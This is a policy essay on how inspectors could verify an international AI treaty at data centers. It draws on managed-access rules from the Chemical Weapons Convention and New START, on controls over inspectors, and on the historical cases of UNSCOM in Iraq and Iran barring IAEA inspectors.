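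A rival that stores ten years of reports can also analyze them again with better software, so the host has to judge each disclosure by what the rival might extract from it later, which nobody can know. Daley expects this to set off a cycle. The host fears what its data might reveal and hands over less. This leaves the other side with more doubt about compliance, and politicians who oppose the treaty use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the host more fearful. Better analysis can speed up the cycle because it helps the monitor both catch cheating and spy.

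Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The evidence of compliance must be separable from the secret, both technically and in how institutions handle it, and the host must be able to check what the inspectorate collected, kept and passed on. Promising that inspectors will ignore what they should not have seen is not enough. The inspectorate would have to test what leaks when someone asks the same question many times or combines the answers with other data, and limit how long it keeps records. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state. He cites recent research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but a treaty would require much more. No such safeguard could restrict what a rival infers from its own satellites and spies.

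On a more optimistic view, better sensors let states verify more while intruding less. Daley accepts this but calls it "only half of the ledger". The historical evidence for it is decent. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Inspections were needed partly because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so better instruments would have made some of them unnecessary. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the missile limits of the 1970s possible, but Vaynman and Volpe give more of the credit to the visible differences between missiles and space rockets, which somewhat weakens the case for sensors.

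How much a sensor could expose depends on what it reports. The one designed for the missile factory answered a single question about each missile. A data center device that gave one yes-or-no answer a month would release at most 12 bits of information a year, although even one bit can be valuable if it confirms that a large training run has started. A power meter read every second produces more than 31 million readings a year, and nobody can list in advance everything they might reveal. The optimists have a strong case for devices that report very little, but a much weaker one for devices like the power meter.

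### The inspectorate as a target

A neutral inspectorate could see everything it needed and tell the other governments only whether the host had complied. Coe and Vaynman say this would remove the conflict in principle, but a state may fear that the inspectorate is biased or that its adversary will penetrate it. The second fear has a precedent in Iraq, where the CIA reportedly used United Nations inspections for its own purposes.

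An intelligence service can also target the inspectorate's offices. In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russians near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and the Netherlands expelled them. The Dutch government made the case public that October and identified the men as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. It said they had parked a car beside the building with equipment in the trunk for breaking into the organization's wireless network. At the time, the OPCW was dealing with the nerve agent attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, for which Britain blamed Russia. Dutch and British officials said the men also planned to travel to a Swiss laboratory that analyzes samples for the OPCW. Russia denied the accusations and described the trip as routine.

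If the Dutch account of this operation is right, a government was prepared to send officers across Europe to get close to an inspectorate's network. The operation also shows that the laboratories and contractors around an inspectorate need protection too. Because the Dutch stopped it, it doesn't show what a successful operation would have yielded. An AI inspectorate might be a more attractive target than the OPCW was. Its files could contain the location, chip count and security arrangements of every declared site in several countries, which would interest the treaty's parties, states outside it and criminals.

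If the two rivals inspect each other directly, the host has to assume that the other government will keep and study everything its inspectors bring home. An international body offers more protection, but it gathers all its members' secrets in one place. Either way, the person described in the table's right-hand column may be someone the host never agreed to admit.

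## Writing rules of access that protect those secrets

Before admitting inspectors, a host has to negotiate what they may see, touch, measure and take away. Arms control negotiators call these limits managed access. They have written them for chemical plants and missile bases, where inspectors also had to verify some facts without learning others. A treaty on data centers could borrow much of that text.

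### Shrouded equipment and covered warheads

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit working factories that hold trade secrets, and they could also enter military bases if a violation is suspected. The rules for their visits are in the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, usually called the Verification Annex, which is available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Part II covers inspections in general, and Part X, on challenge inspections, contains most of the rules on managed access.

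Under Part X the host must allow "the greatest degree of access", but it may protect national security and secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may clear papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off data displays. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether banned chemicals are present. It may also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings, or of rooms in a sensitive building, instead of entering them all.

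In return, a host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. It might lift part of a shroud or let the team look into a room from the doorway. The host may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. The inspectors report how much access they got and whether it was enough.

New START dealt with the narrower problem of counting the warheads on a missile without revealing their shape, which gives away something about their design. At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads were on each deployed missile, and the inspectors then chose a missile to check. This order matters because the hosts had to commit to a number for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would pick. The hosts then showed the chosen missile's front end with a cover over each warhead, so that the inspectors could count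 the warheads without seeing them. If the hosts said that an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check with a radiation detector of an agreed type.

New START allowed up to ten visits a year at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at other sites, which limited both cost and exposure. Eighteen visits were enough to be useful only because the two governments also exchanged a lot of data. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, each missile, launcher and bomber had its own identifier, and each side notified the other when it moved one. The visits were spot checks on a list that the host had to keep up to date. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes this system as less costly and complex than START I's.

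A visit to count declared chips would resemble a New START inspection, since both sides know in advance what the team needs to see. An investigation of a suspected violation is closer to the problem the Convention faces, because nobody can list beforehand what evidence might settle it. An AI treaty would probably need rules for both kinds of inspection.

### From the notice to the briefing

Negotiators first have to decide how much warning the host gets. For a challenge inspection, Part X requires at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country's point of entry. With only that much notice, the team should be inside most declared facilities within 39 hours of the notice. At an undeclared site, the two sides may first argue about the boundary, and full access can take five days.

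Shorter notice gives a host less time to hide a violation, but it also gives an honest host less time to lock away papers, so that host may close more rooms. The right notice period for a data center depends largely on what the operator could undo in that time. An operator can stop a forbidden job in seconds, so no realistic notice period would preserve evidence of how the chips were being used. Removing thousands of servers takes trucks and many hours of work, so one or two days' notice looks tolerable for a visit that counts hardware, but five days looks too long.

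Inspectors need to know on arrival that they are at the right place. Each START I team used two satellite receivers that the host supplied with manuals in English and Russian, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol*. Negotiators settled even smaller matters years ahead to prevent arguments at the airport. Under New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, each side had ten days to object to the types of airplane that would bring the inspectors.

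The team also needs to know what is leaving the site. In a challenge inspection under Part X, the host starts recording departing vehicles before the inspectors reach the perimeter. The inspectors then take over and may look inside vehicles, within limits, but they may not search people or private cars. This exemption does little harm at a chemical plant, where the production equipment would not fit in a car, but AI chips would fit easily. A data center treaty could allow searches of bags and cars for hardware during the few days of a visit. These searches could not stop model weights from leaving, because the operator can send those over the network.

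Next, the host checks the team's equipment. Under Part II it may confirm that each device matches its approved description and carries the right documents and markings, and turn away any that does not. This check is fast but would probably miss a skilled alteration. Washington and Moscow agreed on a more thorough check for radiation detectors. The host had up to five days to examine the detectors and could partly take them apart in front of their owners, provided it did not damage them. Starting such an examination when the team landed would make a short-notice visit impossible, so the two sides could instead keep approved instruments in the host country under joint seal and examine them between visits.

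Inspectors receive a briefing of at most three hours at the site before the inspection begins. India's national authority for the Convention, NACWC, says the briefing covers the plant's layout and activities, access restrictions and confidentiality rules. The host can use this meeting to name the areas it considers sensitive, or the parties can fix those areas in a facility agreement, a standing contract about one site. An agreement prevents disputes when inspectors arrive, which matters because Part X limits a challenge inspection to 84 hours. But if the agreement permanently closes certain rooms, a cheating host can put its unreported chips there. It seems better to agree on the methods in advance (for instance, no connection to any port) and leave every room open to selection.

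The briefing should also follow New START's sequence. The host would hand over a signed inventory of every rack and server before the inspectors choose which racks to check.

### In the server hall

A fixed route protects secrets best, but the host can prepare everything along it. Inspectors who choose their own route can follow up a suspicion, but they can also explore whatever interests their intelligence service. With a random draw, neither side picks the rooms. Both sides have to trust the draw, so numbered balls in a bag may be better than a computer program. Inspectors could also make a few choices themselves, for example by drawing eight of ten racks at random and choosing the other two.

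Before the team enters, the staff turn the screens off and log out of the consoles. The inspectors leave their phones and laptops outside. Part II gives inspectors the right to contact their headquarters throughout a visit, which they could do from a room away from the hall. The inspectors don't connect anything to any port, because a connection that can transmit a serial number might also transmit model weights.

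They can then scan the servers' outer labels and compare them with the inventory. A label identifies the server but not the eight chips inside it. To check the chips, somebody has to shut the server down, slide it out and open it. Chemical inspectors are not allowed to operate a plant themselves and have to ask the staff to do it. The host's technician could likewise open the server that the inspectors have selected, cover the parts they don't need to see and show them the chip identifiers. This interrupts paid work, so the host will want the sample to be small. The host could also run a software query that lists all the chips and print the result, but the inspectors would then be relying on the host's computer.

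Photographs work in a similar way under the Convention. The host takes them at the inspectors' request, the inspectors check that each picture shows what they asked for, and both sides keep a copy. Because the host takes the pictures, it can keep a neighboring rack or a whiteboard out of the frame. The host must be able to produce prints on the spot, which leaves it little time to alter them.

Inspectors should record the results on a form with agreed fields, such as the rack number, server identifier, chip type, number of chips and condition of the seal. But a violation may not fit any of these fields, and an inspector who sees power cables running through a wall where the plans show nothing must be able to write that down. Part II has a workable rule for this, under which inspectors ask the host to explain, have the object photographed if the explanation does not satisfy them, and include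 the open question in their report. An AI treaty could add one free-text field for such questions and let the host read it before the team leaves.

Inspectors also need to see records, and the host will care most about whether they take copies. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex), plans and photographs that only matter for one site may stay locked up there. Inspectors who can only read a repair log in a closed room cannot run their own analysis or compare it with logs from other sites. The host might also rewrite the log before the next visit. Inspectors could detect this by taking away a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string of characters that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. A hash reveals practically nothing about a long log. But inspectors need actual totals to add up chip-hours across sites, so some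 figures have to leave the site.

### Who owns the instruments

The host may worry that a scanner brought by the inspectors records more than it should, while the inspectors may worry that one provided by the host shows false results. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW keeps, calibrates and approves its own equipment, and the host protects itself by checking that equipment at the point of entry. The positioning receivers used under START I are a precedent for having the host provide the equipment, but a false chip count is harder to expose than a false position, which inspectors can easily detect with a map and a landmark.

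For simple jobs, it may not matter much who owns the equipment. Inspectors can test a host's label scanner by scanning labels they brought themselves and reading the labels on a few servers by eye. A camera that runs for months is a harder case. Scher and Thiergart want cameras to confirm that declared chips stay in their data center. A view of the door would be enough for that, but any camera that could see the screens would be a spying device, no matter who owned it.

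Where ownership does matter, the two sides can buy several identical devices and choose among them at random. Suppose they buy ten scanners. The host picks three and takes them apart, the inspectors do the same with another three, and the team uses one of the remaining four under joint seal. If one side had tampered with five of the ten, at least one of the six examined devices would be altered, because only five are clean. If it had tampered with only one, that device would have a 60 percent chance of being examined and a 10 percent chance of being used. The method fails if the examiners cannot recognize the alteration, so the devices should be simple, with no radio and as little memory as possible. It also gets expensive with complex instruments, because neither side will want to reuse a device that the other has taken apart.

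### Leaving the site and writing the report

At the end of a chemical inspection, the inspectors and the host review the preliminary findings together. The inspectors hand over a list of all samples, copies and other material they intend to take away. Their leader signs it, and the host's representative countersigns to show he has read it. This review must finish within 24 hours of the end of the inspection.

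The OPCW's confidentiality policy, last revised in 2017, adds physical measures. Inspectors may have to change clothes, leave personal articles outside a sensitive area or have their equipment cleaned. A part of the equipment that carries unrelated confidential information, such as a memory card, can stay at the site, and so can the whole device if nothing else works. Information that the host considers confidential may leave only if the host consents or has received a copy. This protection is strong, but it can conflict with the rule that inspectors' papers are as inviolable as a diplomat's. A data center treaty could avoid the conflict by having inspectors write only on numbered sheets with a carbon copy for the host.

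None of these measures can erase what an inspector remembers. A trained observer might remember the cooling layout of a hall, but could hardly memorize a useful part of a model's weights. That is another reason to concentrate on ports and devices rather than on hiding every rack.

For a routine visit, the inspectors write a factual report within ten days, and the host can attach comments. After a challenge inspection, they write a preliminary report within 72 hours of their return, and the host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days. The host may ask the OPCW not to circulate unrelated confidential details, but the OPCW decides. Giving the host a say reduces its need to protect itself by showing less during the visit, and leaving the decision to the OPCW prevents the host from deleting findings along with secrets.

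A visit can follow all these rules and still go wrong. The signs below do not prove bad faith, and most matter only if they recur.

| Step | Sign that the visit is not verifying enough | Sign that secrets are escaping |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Power use falls after each notice and recovers when the team leaves | Screens and papers are still exposed when the team arrives |
| Arrival | The log of departing vehicles has gaps | Inspectors take pictures outside the agreed boundary |
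| Equipment check | The host keeps rejecting a device that both sides approved | A device differs from its description |
| Briefing | The list of sensitive rooms grows with each visit | Inspectors ask about customers or future models |
| Route | Rooms that come up in the draw are often "under repair" | Free choices keep landing on the same guarded room |
| Examination | The team marks many servers as "could not confirm" | The team requests readings for which the form has no field |
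| Records | The log for the relevant weeks is missing | Requests go into more detail than any check uses |
| Exit check | The host holds back measurements that the findings depend on | The team has an item that is not on the signed list |
| Report | The same open question returns in report after report | Details of a visit turn up in a rival's planning or in the press |

### The files after the visit

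The OPCW sorts confidential information into three classes: restricted, protected and highly protected. The state that supplies the information chooses the class. An inspector who comes across sensitive information with no label must treat it as highly protected. Staff store files under codes that hide which plant they describe, as far as verification allows, and record who has read them and when. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives access to its files. The policy also addresses the danger Daley describes, in which harmless records add up to a secret. If staff combine documents and the result is more sensitive than its sources, they must give it a higher class.

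All member states routinely receive the declarations they need to judge each other's compliance, whatever their classification. That rule would need to change for data centers. It makes little difference between two governments, but in a treaty with 50 members, the list of every site and its chips would go to 50 capitals, and each would have to keep it safe. The inspectorate could instead send the full list only to the governments with the most computing capacity and give the others totals for each country, though the others may object to being second-class members.

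Second, the policy is stricter about secrecy than about deletion. Inspectors must return or destroy confidential material that turns out to be irrelevant. Other confidential material stays classified indefinitely unless the state sets a limit, and the staff may keep it. The host would want a deletion date because later analysis may reveal more. But inspectors sometimes need old records to notice a slow change or trace a missing chip. A fair compromise might be to delete the details of each rack once the next count has confirmed them, and keep only the chip identifiers and site totals.

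The penalties for disclosing secrets are modest. Under the Confidentiality Annex, employees sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, although their duty not to disclose has no end date. The OPCW can discipline current staff, and it can censure former staff, bar them from future jobs and withhold some of their financial entitlements. After a serious breach, the Director-General may lift an inspector's immunity so that a national court can try them. The OPCW itself is not liable for breaches by its staff. A 20-person commission can consider disputes, but its recommendations bind the parties only if they have agreed to arbitration.

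These penalties may deter a careless inspector, or one who wants to sell a customer list. They are unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence officer, whose government would reward and shelter him. The penalties also would not compensate a company for stolen model weights. The host's main protection is to keep the inspectorate from collecting secrets at all, since storage rules can only limit the damage from what it does collect.

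### What the rehearsals taught

Before the Convention was complete, governments tried out the draft rules on their own chemical plants and military bases. Britain began practice inspections at its military sites in the late 1980s, and its officials concluded that managed access could protect even very sensitive places if the staff had prepared for it. In June 1992, Spain sent a report on a trial challenge inspection to the Conference on Disarmament, the body in Geneva that negotiated the treaty. In most of these trials, however, the inspectors and the hosts worked for the same government, so the trials were a good test of whether the procedures were practical but revealed little about how they would hold up against a host that was cheating or a team that was spying.

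The OPCW has carried out thousands of routine inspections, so the general rules work in ordinary factories. But no government requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so the managed access rules in Part X had not been tested in a real dispute.

From 2007 onward, Britain and Norway worked on the harder problem of whether inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another state had dismantled a warhead. The inspectors could not be allowed to see the warhead, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids passing on knowledge of how to build one. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles. The Norwegians played the nuclear power and dismantled a mock weapon containing a harmless radioactive source, while the British played the inspectors. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on managed access to a sensitive facility.

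Britain and Norway also built an information barrier together. This is a measuring device that hides its detailed readings and shows only a green or red light, depending on whether the object meets an agreed criterion. One lesson was that both sides should design such a device jointly from the start, with electronics simple enough for each to check. If one side builds it alone, the other has to search a finished product for tricks. A data center version might measure a rack's power use and show only whether it stayed below an agreed level. Britain and Norway are allies, though, and had no reason to deceive each other, so the exercises are better evidence about good design than about how the United States and China would work together.

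### Hiding behind the shroud

An obvious objection to managed access is that a host could hide a violation under any shroud. Defenders reply that the host does not know which rooms the inspectors will pick at random, and that it must give them other evidence about whatever it covers.

Suppose a site has 40 rooms, the host has hidden unreported chips in four of them, and the inspectors would recognize the chips if they went in. If they draw ten rooms at random, they have about a 70 percent chance of entering at least one of the four. If all the hidden chips are in one room, the chance falls to 25 percent. If the host can declare six rooms too sensitive to enter, it will put the chips there, and the chance drops to zero however many other rooms the inspectors draw. Random selection therefore helps only if the draw includes the sensitive rooms. Otherwise, detecting chips in those rooms depends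 on other evidence.

For hardware, that evidence can be good. Suppose an eight-chip server needs about 10 kilowatts. If the cables and cooling of a closed room support only 50 kilowatts, the room holds at most five such servers, or 40 chips. Inspectors can check the cables and pipes from the corridor. Even if all 40 rooms were closed and had the same limit, the site could hide no more than 1,600 chips, well below the 5,000 or so that might make a useful contribution to a large covert training run. A closed military hall with a 20-megawatt supply, however, could hold 16,000 chips. The host could still keep it closed if it agreed to count 16,000 chips against its national limit, whether or not they were there.

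The reply is much weaker when the treaty limits what the chips compute. Cables and pipes reveal only a hall's capacity, and looking in from the doorway does not help either. Evidence of what the chips compute would have to come from job logs, code or the model itself, which the host wanted to cover.

The wording of the duty leaves another gap, because Part X requires the host to make "every reasonable effort" but also lets it decide whether to lift part of a shroud. The inspectors can only report that they were not satisfied, and governments must then decide whether the host was protecting a secret or hiding a violation. An AI treaty could narrow this gap by listing acceptable substitutes for access to each kind of closed room in advance, and by counting a room as full of chips if the host offers none of them. Under a cap on chips, that room would then count toward the host's limit. Under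 a cap on training runs, the host could still hide a violation entirely unless the two sides had a trusted cluster or some other instrument to check the records that inspectors may not read.

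## Choosing and controlling the inspectors

Access rules limit what inspectors may see, but the host still has to let particular people into its buildings. It will want to know who pays them, who else they might report to and where they will work next. The other side needs inspectors who can recognize a violation and are not afraid to report it. These needs often conflict, because measures that reassure the host tend to exclude skilled people or make the remaining inspectors less independent.

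### Three possible employers

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) distinguishes three kinds of inspectors. Party-on-party inspectors work for one treaty state and inspect another. Agreement-established inspectors work for an organization that the treaty creates. Delegated inspectors come from an existing organization.

The INF Treaty used party-on-party inspectors, meaning that each side inspected the other. The United States kept thirty inspectors beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years to watch every truck that left, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each government trusts its own inspectors and can send specialists from its own laboratories. Each also has a reason to avoid abusing inspections, because the other side can retaliate against its sites. But the host has to treat every inspector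 as a possible intelligence officer, and other countries may dismiss the findings as partisan. The arrangement also becomes unwieldy as more states join. If every party inspects every other, two states need two sets of inspections, ten need 90 and fifty need 2,450.

A new organization avoids that problem, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect its findings to be harder to dismiss as political. Their model is the OPCW, which has roughly 100 inspectors. The new organization could write its staff rules to suit AI, but it would have to hire and train everyone before the first visit.

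An existing organization such as the IAEA already has staff rules, legal protections and experience with hostile hosts. But the IAEA's inspectors are experts on uranium, and the agency would bring its existing disputes into the new treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise against giving it this extra work.

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, recommends starting with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee AI laboratories, while laying the groundwork for an international inspectorate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a technical body that would coordinate verification for the whole coalition, but the United States and China would also verify compliance independently.

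Mutual inspection seems better for a first treaty between those two countries. Both governments would probably insist on doing their own inspections, and no neutral organization has the necessary staff yet. A new organization would be worth its cost once several other countries with large data centers joined the treaty.

### What the treaty record can show

The analysis by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, published in June 2026, covers 99 compliance mechanisms (arrangements for checking that states keep their promises) in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It uses a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Bilateral treaties used party-on-party inspectors in 95 percent of their mechanisms, while multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors, from either a new or an existing organization, in 47.4 percent.

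Chennery and colleagues give more detail from the same database, though they count 31 agreements instead of 33. Of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, 58 were party-on-party. Of the 38 multilateral ones, 53 percent were party-on-party, 26 percent used a body set up by the treaty and 21 percent used an outside body. The 47.4 percent that used an institution is therefore 18 mechanisms, and even multilateral treaties relied on party-on-party inspection slightly more often than on an institution.

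These figures are good evidence of what governments have been willing to sign. When two states made a deal, they almost always chose to inspect each other directly. The figures do not show whether the inspections worked, or whether the choice of inspectors affected the results. A rule that was never used counts as much as one that led to thousands of visits, and the IAEA alone carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. Many of the bilateral mechanisms probably come from a few American-Soviet treaties whose negotiators reused earlier text, so they are not 58 separate decisions. None of the treaties limits a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

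Institutions handled nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, but only 21 percent of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters in hostile situations. That is plausible, but 13 is a small number, and a right to request a challenge inspection can go unused for decades.

### Controls from nomination to the next job

The parties have to guard against espionage, sabotage, bribery, bias and intimidation, whoever employs the inspectors. Part II of the Verification Annex on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site contains wording that a treaty could reuse for many of the controls, which start long before the first visit.

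The inspectorate first sends each member state a list of nominees with their names, nationalities, ranks, qualifications and professional experience. A host can then check the nominees for links to a foreign intelligence service. The list also gives the host's own intelligence service time to prepare a file on every inspector, including any debts or relatives that might make the person easy to bribe or threaten.

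The host then has 30 days to refuse anyone on the list, without giving a reason. Anyone it does not refuse is accepted. It can object later, but the objection takes effect only after another 30 days, and once the host has been told of an inspection it cannot remove anyone from that team. This right protects the host against spies and people it considers biased, but a host with something to hide will be tempted to refuse the best inspectors. If refusals leave too few people, the head of the OPCW can take the matter to its Executive Council.

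Background checks are meant to find spies and people vulnerable to bribery, but it is hard to decide who should carry them out. The inspector's own government knows the most about the person, yet it may be planting a spy. The host has the strongest motive to be thorough, but a full investigation would give it private information it could use for blackmail. The inspectorate is the most neutral of the three but has the fewest resources. It might be reasonable for the inspectorate to examine careers, finances and business ties, and for the host to check the names against its own intelligence files.

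A secrecy oath, like the agreements OPCW employees sign, mainly deters careless talk and the sale of information. It may also stop an inspector from reporting that superiors have hidden evidence of a violation. A treaty could avoid this by letting inspectors report such cases confidentially to all parties.

Immunity protects inspectors from intimidation. Under Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, the host may not arrest inspectors or enter their living quarters, and it may not prosecute them for their official work, even after they have left. The host therefore cannot put a spy on trial without the OPCW's consent. If the treaty parties inspected each other directly, that consent would presumably have to come from the government that sent the spy.

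Constant escort makes it harder for inspectors to wander off, plant a device or damage equipment, and it gives an honest inspector a witness against false accusations. Part II provides for an escort if the host asks for one, as long as the escort does not delay the team. Indian law goes further, according to NACWC, and requires an officer to accompany inspectors and observe everything they do. But an escort also lets the host learn what interests the inspectors, and the host's employees may be afraid to speak. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a former UN inspector recalls that Iraqi security officers watched the Iraqi staff as closely as they watched the inspectors, and that the staff's lives were at stake if they made a mistake.

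Mixed-nationality teams reduce bias and make secret work for one government riskier, because colleagues from other countries are watching. Suppose three of 30 inspectors are secretly agents of one government. An inspector working alone has a 10 percent chance of being an agent, but the chance that both members of a randomly drawn pair are agents is below 1 percent. Pairs protect well against tampering, but a single agent can still memorize information and report it at home. Teams also lose some skill if the inspectorate chooses members by nationality, and they may need interpreters.

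Rotating inspectors among sites makes bribery less rewarding, because an inspector may not return to the same site for years. It also keeps inspectors from becoming too friendly with the people they check. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside laboratory and data center employees, which would make that risk high. But a newcomer is less likely to notice that a wall has moved, and rotation exposes each site's secrets to more people.

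Limits on inspectors' later employment make it harder for a company to bribe an inspector with the offer of a well-paid job after a favorable report. They also delay when an inspector could use one company's secrets at another. Part II only bars inspectors from working for personal profit in the host's territory. An AI treaty would need a longer ban, which would discourage the specialists companies most want to hire from becoming inspectors.

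### How American intelligence used UN inspections in Iraq

The best-documented abuse of an inspectorate happened in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to confirm that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM borrowed inspectors and equipment from governments, and even its deputy head, Charles Duelfer, was on loan from the US State Department (*Interview with Charles Duelfer*, Yale-UN Oral History, 2000).

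American intelligence services listened to Iraqi communications through UNSCOM in two operations. UNSCOM's leaders knew about one, which used scanners to pick up the radio messages Iraq sent while hiding things from inspectors. Scott Ritter, who ran the team's intelligence gathering, told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that operators sent the encrypted signals by satellite to Bahrain, where the CIA decrypted and interpreted them before returning the results. The Americans therefore saw everything first and, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, gave UNSCOM's leaders only the part relevant to disarmament.

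The other operation was secret even from the heads of UNSCOM. Gellman (1999) described it in the Washington Post, citing documents and unnamed US government employees. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi weapons and research sites, and inspectors originally drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in them that intercepted microwave messages between Iraqi commanders. These were ordinary military communications, mostly unrelated to banned weapons. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American colonel, clashed with the lead engineer over how little the engineer disclosed, and the US government eventually recalled the colonel.

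American officials told Gellman that they had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control. They went ahead because they thought the stakes were high and discovery was unlikely. But several people became suspicious. Some of UNSCOM's technical staff noticed brief transmissions when American spy planes flew over. An Iranian agent in Baghdad told Tehran about encrypted signals from the UN building, and Britain intercepted his message. In May 1997 Britain asked the Americans for an explanation and, according to Gellman's sources, received none.

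On 6 January 1999, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe made public the operation that UNSCOM knew about, citing people in the office of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan. The US government confirmed that it had intercepted radio messages but said it had done so at UNSCOM's request. An official quoted by CBS News denied that intelligence gathered for UNSCOM had served to undermine the Iraqi regime. Gellman's detailed story about the hidden antennas followed on 2 March. The government neither confirmed nor denied it at the time, and never officially confirmed it later. Rolf Ekeus, who had led UNSCOM until 1997, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians had constantly taken the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas.

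Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the inspectors left on 16 December, just before American and British airstrikes. The revelations of spying did not drive them out, but made it harder for them to return. Arms Control Today wrote that UNSCOM's credibility "may have been fatally undermined". *Disarming Iraq?* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2004) puts more weight on Iraq's limited cooperation and on the split in the Security Council, where Russia, China and France wanted to replace UNSCOM with a monitoring agency. The two explanations are compatible, since proof of spying helped those who already wanted UNSCOM gone.

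UNSCOM and its successor had no weapons inspectors in Iraq for almost four years, until November 2002. In March 2003, the United States and its allies invaded, claiming that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons. They later found no large stocks. Nobody can know whether Iraq would have readmitted a cleaner inspectorate sooner, or whether that inspectorate's findings would have changed the decision to invade.

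In March 1999, a UN expert panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The Acronym Institute reports that the panel also wanted intelligence to flow into the inspectorate but not out of it. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM, hired its inspectors as UN civil servants. Only two people at UNMOVIC received intelligence, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank. The reform also gave governments an excuse to exclude competent people. De Messieres reported for the same institute that some Security Council members wanted to placate Iraq by keeping experienced arms control professionals out of UNMOVIC.

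Several of the usual controls were in place in Iraq. UNSCOM's staff came from many countries, Iraqi security officers followed the teams, and Iraqi technicians could examine the relay stations. If Gellman's account is right, these controls were not enough, because one country's technicians controlled the whole relay system. Negotiators of a data center treaty should therefore worry at least as much about the people who install and repair cameras as about visiting scientists. The treaty could require two people from different countries to carry out every installation and repair, and bar governments from processing the inspectorate's data.

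The State Department's spokesman argued at the time that Iraq was no precedent, because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. He had a point, since a country that joins an AI treaty voluntarily would lose something if its spying came to light. But the officials who approved the operation in Iraq did so even though they also had something to lose.

### Iran and the right to refuse

A host that has the right to refuse named inspectors can use it to remove experienced ones. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its approval of several IAEA inspectors who, according to the IAEA (2023), were among the agency's most experienced and had unique knowledge of uranium enrichment. The agency said they made up about a third of its core group for Iran. A diplomat quoted by Dawn (2023) said that Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors, and that there had been no American or British ones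 to begin with.

The IAEA acknowledged that its agreement with Iran formally permitted Iran to bar the inspectors. Iran's foreign ministry called the move retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor (2023). That reason concerned the conduct of governments, not of the individual inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the decision a "very serious blow" to the agency's work, according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023).

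Iranian politicians have also accused inspectors of spying, with much less to support it. In July 2025, shortly after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, a senior member of parliament, Mahmoud Nabavian, said that Iran had found "spy chips" in inspectors' shoes. According to Okaz's *إيران*, a Saudi newspaper report on his interview, he also accused Grossi of passing Iran's confidential reports to Israel. Nabavian said there was evidence and pointed to documents that Iran claims to have taken from Israel, but outsiders cannot check either charge from the published interview.

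Nabavian also complained that confidential information about Iran's program appears in newspapers, which is at least partly true. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), for example, relies on a confidential IAEA report that the Associated Press had seen. That does not implicate the inspectors, because the IAEA had circulated the report to its member states, any of which could have leaked it.

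By 2026 the dispute had moved from individual inspectors to access to sites. Iran has not let the IAEA into the bombed sites since June 2025. According to JNS's *IAEA*, Iran wrote in February that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and attacks. By then, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except an unfinished power plant. In June, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*, Iran's deputy foreign minister called an IAEA report on the lack of access a "tool of political pressure". In November, Iran said that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States threatened further attacks.

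Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program. Nothing suggests that an inspector has tried to collect it, but the maximum reward is more than 150 times an annual salary of $130,000, which is near the top of an inspector's pay. A secrecy oath is unlikely to outweigh such an offer for someone willing to sell information. Parties to an AI treaty could promise not to offer rewards to each other's inspectors or to those of a joint inspectorate.

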